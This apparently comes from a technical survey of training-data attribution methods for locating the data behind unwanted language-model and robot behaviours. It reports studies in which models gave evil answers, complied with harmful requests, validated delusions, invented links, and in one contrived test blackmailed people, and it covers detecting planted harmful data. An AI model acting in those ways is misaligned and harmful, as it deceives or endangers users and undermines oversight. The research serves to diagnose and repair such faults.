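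The scores also depend on the model. On career and educational advice, rankings from two different models were sometimes negatively correlated, while rankings from different training runs of the same model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. Scores from other models still helped to filter OLMo's training data, but usually less than its own scores did. An auditor who calculates influence on a small model may therefore remove the wrong examples from a larger model's training data.

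The researchers used the same questions to calculate influence and to measure misalignment. The influence scores were not merely fitted to particular questions, though, because calculating them from only half of the questions gave much the same results on the full set. The researchers did not compare their query with one that ignores the grades, so they did not measure how much the grades contributed.

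### Should the query be a loss at all?

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Concept Influence* that the loss on a single response is the wrong query for a broad trait such as sycophancy or malice, because it favours training examples that only superficially resemble the response. In one example, a model fine-tuned on extreme opinions answered a question about revenge by recommending a weapon, and also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free speech laws. The researchers grouped the training examples by the sparse-autoencoder latents that the examples activated. An ordinary influence function ranked groups about legal terms, tax relief and cooking as the most influential.

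Their alternative is to measure how a training example affects the activation of a concept inside the model. They represent the concept by a direction $v$ in the activations of one layer, found with a probe or a sparse autoencoder. Write $a(x')$ for the layer's activations on a test input $x'$. With the sign chosen so that a positive score means that training on $z$ strengthens the concept, the influence of $z$ is

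$$\mathcal I_v(z)=-\nabla_\theta\bigl(v\cdot a(x')\bigr)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z)$$

This method is the usual influence function with the concept's activation as the query. For the revenge example, the top groups of training data now concerned slavery and oppression, conspiracy theories and crime. A person has to judge whether the concept is undesirable, because the formula works equally well for desirable concepts such as kindness.

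Kowal and colleagues also show how this score relates to much simpler ones. They first drop the Hessian. What remains links the concept to the training example through two matrices, which describe how the activations on each input depend on the parameters. Replacing the product of these matrices with the identity leaves

$$-v\cdot\nabla_a L(z)$$

The negative gradient is the direction in which the activations should move to make the training response more likely. The researchers approximate it by taking the activations on the training response and subtracting those on the response the model would have written itself. Projecting this difference onto $v$ gives a score called projection difference. Leaving out the model's own response gives a simpler score, the vector filter. The table shows how long each method took to score 1,000 examples.

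| Method | Score | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | influence on the loss | 1,161 seconds |
| Concept Influence | influence on $v\cdot a(x')$ | 1,170 seconds |
| Projection difference | $v\cdot\bigl(a_{\text{training response}}-a_{\text{own response}}\bigr)$ | 142 seconds |
| Vector filter | $v\cdot a_{\text{training response}}$ | 57 seconds |

The vector filter is about 20 times as fast as an influence function, but Concept Influence is no faster than one. The times for the two slower methods don't include calculating the inverse Hessian.

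The vector filter leaves out the comparison with the model's own response, which can change the ranking. Suppose one training response measures 6 along an "evil" direction, and the model's own response to that prompt measures 5. Another training response measures 3, and the model's own measures −2. The vector filter ranks the first training response higher. Projection difference scores them 1 and 5, ranking the second higher because it differs more from what the model already does.

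To test the scores, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B on four datasets: extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and incorrect solutions to maths problems. Half of each dataset was harmless. They removed the examples with the highest or lowest scores, retrained the models, and had a judge rate how evil or sycophantic their answers were. Concept Influence worked best on all four datasets for evil answers from Qwen. The simpler scores often did well when the training data resembled the test questions. However, the vector filter sometimes failed completely on the maths mistakes, which look nothing like an evil answer.

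These results are weaker evidence against loss queries in general, because the ordinary influence function started from the log-loss of one or five of the model's worst responses, without subtracting the log-loss of a better response to the same prompt. That is output attribution by the definition used here. Paulo and colleagues remove much of the shared topic and wording by weighting good and bad answers in opposite directions. Neither study tests a concept direction against such a graded query, which would be a fairer comparison.

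Kowal and colleagues also filtered real data, a public collection of conversations written by volunteers. Training Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations raised its score for following instructions from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. The vector filter, which needs the least compute, gave the best trade-off, ahead of both methods that use the Hessian. Training on the 5% of conversations it ranked as safest gave the same instruction score of 67, with an evil score of 0.8.

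*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) planted harmful examples in ordinary fine-tuning data, and parameter gradients also did poorly at finding them. Its method compares training and test examples by the model's activations at the end of the prompt and the gradient of the loss with respect to its activations at the start of the response. For Llama 2 7B, 99.6% of the method's top 100 training examples were harmful, compared with 5.6% for a standard influence function and 42.5% for the best of the other gradient methods. The method still uses a loss, so the results suggest that whether a method uses parameters or activations can matter more than whether it uses a loss or a concept. However, the figures measure how many of the top examples were planted, which the mixed-advice experiment showed is an imperfect guide to the effect of removing them.

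### A shortcut in real preference data

In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Xiao and Aranguri studied a naturally occurring fault in OLMo 2 7B. The model refused certain harmful requests after its first stage of fine-tuning, but after direct preference optimisation it complied if the request included a formatting instruction. For example, it complied when asked to write a message of no more than 50 words spreading false information about a competitor, but still refused when the word limit was removed. The formatting instruction does not affect whether the request is harmful, so the model's behaviour resembles reliance on a shortcut.

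The method compares two kinds of change in the model's activations:

1. Find 150 harmful requests with formatting instructions that the model refused before preference training and complied with afterwards.
2. Run the earlier model on both responses to each request. Subtract its average activations on the refusal from those on the harmful answer, then average the differences to get a probe for the behaviour.
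3. For each pair in the preference data, subtract the activations on the rejected response from those on the preferred one.
4. Rank the pairs by the cosine similarity between this difference and the probe.

The probe compares two outputs, but it also relies on a judgement of right and wrong, because the requests were chosen as ones where refusal was clearly the better response. In most of the highest-ranked pairs, the request was harmful or explicit, the preferred response complied and the rejected one refused. In one pair, the request was for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance.

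The researchers removed the top 30,000 of the 378,000 pairs and repeated the preference training. Harmful responses to 120 new requests fell by 63%, and performance did not drop on tests of mathematics, instruction following and unnecessary refusals. Swapping the preferred and rejected responses in those pairs instead reduced harmful responses by 78% but slightly lowered mathematics performance. Twenty language models had generated the responses in the dataset, and removing the data from the four worst models reduced harmful responses by 84%. Averaging over whole sources was therefore more useful for the repair than ranking single pairs.

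At this scale, the probe worked better than both a gradient-based method and a language-model judge that rated toxicity. Once built, it cost about $30 to run, compared with $320 for the gradients and $500 for the judge. However, the other two methods did better when the fewest pairs were removed, so the probe's advantage may not hold for an auditor who can review only a few pairs.

A list of the most influential examples also leaves part of the behaviour unexplained. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* describes a version of OLMo 3 that began to validate users' delusions after preference training. The highest-ranked pair favoured compliance, as expected, but the lowest-ranked one favoured refusal. The ranking doesn't explain why the first kind of example prevailed, because any behaviour has a most influential example, even if thousands of others push the opposite way.

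Summing influence-function scores would not answer this, because the scores of all the training examples sum to zero at a minimum of the training loss. In the two-cue model, the total scores of the 18 shortcut examples and the 8 counterexamples cancel exactly, although the model clearly came to rely on the shortcut. TracIn scores summed over all of training do not cancel this way, so comparing group totals during training is more informative than comparing them at the end.

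Other researchers try to predict a dataset's overall effect before training. Sun, Conmy and Engels, in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, compared activation differences across OLMo 3's preference data with directions for values to predict how the model's ranking of these values would change. Their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.741 with the actual changes. Much of this correlation may reflect the model's readiness to refuse, because many values change together with it.

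Predicting what a model will learn from its training data can reveal faults that nobody thought to look for. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* describes a method that accounted for 90% of the variation in what models learned from a preference dataset. The method uncovered tendencies to invent web links on sensitive subjects and to praise users for nonsensical ideas about physics. The team could only partly remove either fault, so predicting a behaviour from the data does not guarantee a way to prevent it.

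### When removing the data changes nothing

Rosser and Lee (2026) report a much more discouraging result in a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on about 25,000 examples and studied seven behaviours that became more common: bold formatting, presenting both sides of an argument, citing ethical frameworks, leaning liberal, favouring the Chinese government's positions, telling users their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. For each behaviour, they ranked the training examples with EK-FAC, a probe, a comparison of activations and a language-model judge. They then removed the top 10% or 25% and retrained the model.

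For most behaviours, no method beat removing the same number of examples at random. Less than 0.2% of the training examples combined "valid" with a word such as "feelings" or "concern", yet removing 10% of the data did not make the model say less often that feelings were valid. Deleting the bold markers from every training example did not reduce the share of answers with bold text either. A probe seemed to work in one case, for ethical frameworks, but the retrained model had barely learned to act as an assistant.

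Refusal was the exception. Removing the examples that the probe or the judge ranked highest reduced it, and adding such examples to a dataset of coding problems brought it back.

To check that their methods could work, the researchers mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. For each method, they removed 6,000 examples, retrained the model, and measured emergent misalignment.

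| Method | Risky examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0% | 18.72% |
| Random | 50.3% | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.15% |
| Comparison of activations | 67.6% | 6.14% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.65% |
| Language-model judge | 97.3% | 0.00% |
| True source labels | 100.0% | 0.00% |

The probe and the judge clearly worked here, so a general flaw in them is unlikely to explain the failures on broad behaviours. The check is less reassuring for EK-FAC, because each figure comes from 800 answers and the 1.8-point gap between EK-FAC and random removal could easily be due to chance. The activation method removed fewer risky examples than EK-FAC but left half as much misalignment. Paulo and colleagues, by contrast, found that EK-FAC chose fewer bad examples than a classifier but filtered slightly better. Differences in the queries may explain some of the disagreement, but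 together the two results give little reason to prefer EK-FAC to a good judge when the judge can recognise the bad data.

Rosser and Lee think the model already had most of the broad behaviours before their fine-tuning. OLMo 3 had been through an earlier stage of training on 100 billion tokens, which included instructions and worked reasoning. Fine-tuning may have made the model adopt the character of an assistant that already had these behaviours. Training only on coding problems or only on reasoning problems also produced nearly all of them, though bold formatting and validating feelings were weaker and refusal did not increase. Starting the original model's reasoning with "Okay," also made it behave more like the fine-tuned model, except that it refused no more often.

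The other possibility is that fine-tuning does teach the behaviours, but through weak signals in almost every example. Rosser and Lee repeated two of the removal experiments on a version of OLMo 3 from before the intermediate stage. Filtering worked somewhat better, particularly for validating feelings, which supports the first explanation. It still worked less well than they had expected, so the second explanation may be partly right.

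The set-up limits how far these results apply. The researchers used 1% of the original fine-tuning data and trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. Only 49% of the resulting model's answers were usable as assistant responses, compared with 98% for the published model, so a change in a behaviour score could reflect a change in how often the model stayed on task. The judge's rankings may also have been worse because the researchers prompted it to look for signs of deference and uncritical reasoning even when the behaviour was different.

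These weaknesses could hide a modest effect, but they do not explain why four different kinds of method failed on the same behaviours. This is the strongest evidence that some behaviours have no small set of examples that an auditor could delete to repair the model.

Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* reports changing such behaviours by replacing responses instead. SFT is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses. The researchers trained a version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts with responses written by the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro. The trained model often doubted that the year was really 2026, and it blackmailed people in a contrived test scenario. Both behaviours largely disappeared when the researchers used the responses from OLMo's own training data.

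They then looked for the prompts responsible. For 734 prompts, one of the two responses mentioned a date. Using OLMo's responses for these prompts and Gemini's for the rest removed the confusion about dates, but dropping the prompts had almost no effect. The same was true of blackmail when they repeated the test with 540 role-play prompts. The remaining Gemini responses were apparently enough to teach the behaviour unless other examples taught the model something else. This fits the OLMo 2 results, where swapping the labels worked better than removing the pairs.

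Influence scores estimate the effect of removing or reweighting a few examples, so they are poorly suited to a behaviour that any large part of the data can produce. As with duplicated examples, removing one group changes nothing if another is enough to cause the behaviour. If deleting examples doesn't change the behaviour, an auditor should try replacing them before concluding that they had no influence.

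### Attributing a robot's success and failure

Errors are clearer in robots, because a robot either completes its task or fails. *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) studied robots that learn by imitating human demonstrations. All the demonstrations succeed, so there are no wrong labels to find. The trained policy, the network that chooses the robot's actions, can still fail because it learned an unreliable strategy or relied on a misleading cue.

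CUPID first runs the policy several times and records whether each trial $\tau$ succeeds, with $R(\tau)=1$, or fails, with $R(\tau)=-1$. It then calculates how much each step of a demonstration $\xi$ raised the probability of each action in the trial, written $\psi$. For trials of $T$ steps, the demonstration's influence on performance is

$$\Psi(\xi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Bigl[\frac{R(\tau)}{T}\sum_{(s',a')\in\tau}\;\sum_{(s,a)\in\xi}\psi\bigl((s',a'),(s,a)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

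Here $s$ and $a$ are a state and an action in the demonstration, and $s'$ and $a'$ are those in the trial. Without $R$, this would be output attribution, which identifies the demonstrations that led to the robot's actions but doesn't show whether those actions were good. The outcome plays the same role as the judge's grade for a language model.

One experiment tested whether a robot relied on a spurious cue. The robot had to take a book from a shelf by pulling it horizontally, or vertically if another book lay on top. Both motions were equally common in the demonstrations, but the horizontal one occurred more often against a white background. In tests with a white background, the robot often pulled horizontally even when this made the upper book fall, and it succeeded in 11 of 25 trials. After the researchers retrained the policy on demonstrations chosen with CUPID, the robot succeeded in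 21 of 25.

A rival method, Demo-SCORE, trains a classifier to distinguish states in failed trials from those in successful ones. It attributed the failures to the stacked book, because the book's position differed between failures and successes while the background was white in every test. CUPID identified which demonstrations had taught the wrong action, and so traced the failures to horizontal pulls against a white background. This is an advantage over only comparing a model's mistakes with its successes, although that comparison was enough to find the shortcut in the two-cue example.

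In another task, the robot had to tuck a bin under a shelf. In two-thirds of the demonstrations, the demonstrator slid the bin, and in the rest, they picked it up and moved it. The researchers then changed how the weight was distributed inside the bin, which made sliding unreliable, and the policy failed every time. Retraining on demonstrations chosen by CUPID raised its success rate to between 84% and 88%. Since every original trial had failed, $R$ was always −1 and the error scores were the output scores with the sign reversed. The outcome adds more information when some trials succeed and others fail, as they did with the books.

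Both tests used conditions in which the policy's habits caused failures. Trials like the original demonstrations would have given CUPID much less information. The method also does not determine how many demonstrations to remove. On one simulated task, removing almost any of them made the policy worse, while on another about 15% of the data was enough. The scores ignore interactions between demonstrations, and someone still has to look at the harmful demonstrations to notice the white background.

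These failures resemble goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. For example, an agent trained by reinforcement learning to collect a coin that always lies at the right end of a level may learn to run right instead. An auditor could place the coin elsewhere, record the agent's reward, and ask which training episodes led it to run past the coin.

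CUPID's formula would not transfer directly to this case because it assumes a fixed set of demonstrations, whereas an agent trained by reinforcement learning generates its own data. Removing one episode would change the agent's later actions, and therefore every later episode. The auditor could instead divide the error among groups of levels by retraining the agent with and without each group, as Data Shapley does with examples. Levels with the coin in different places would be the natural group to add first.
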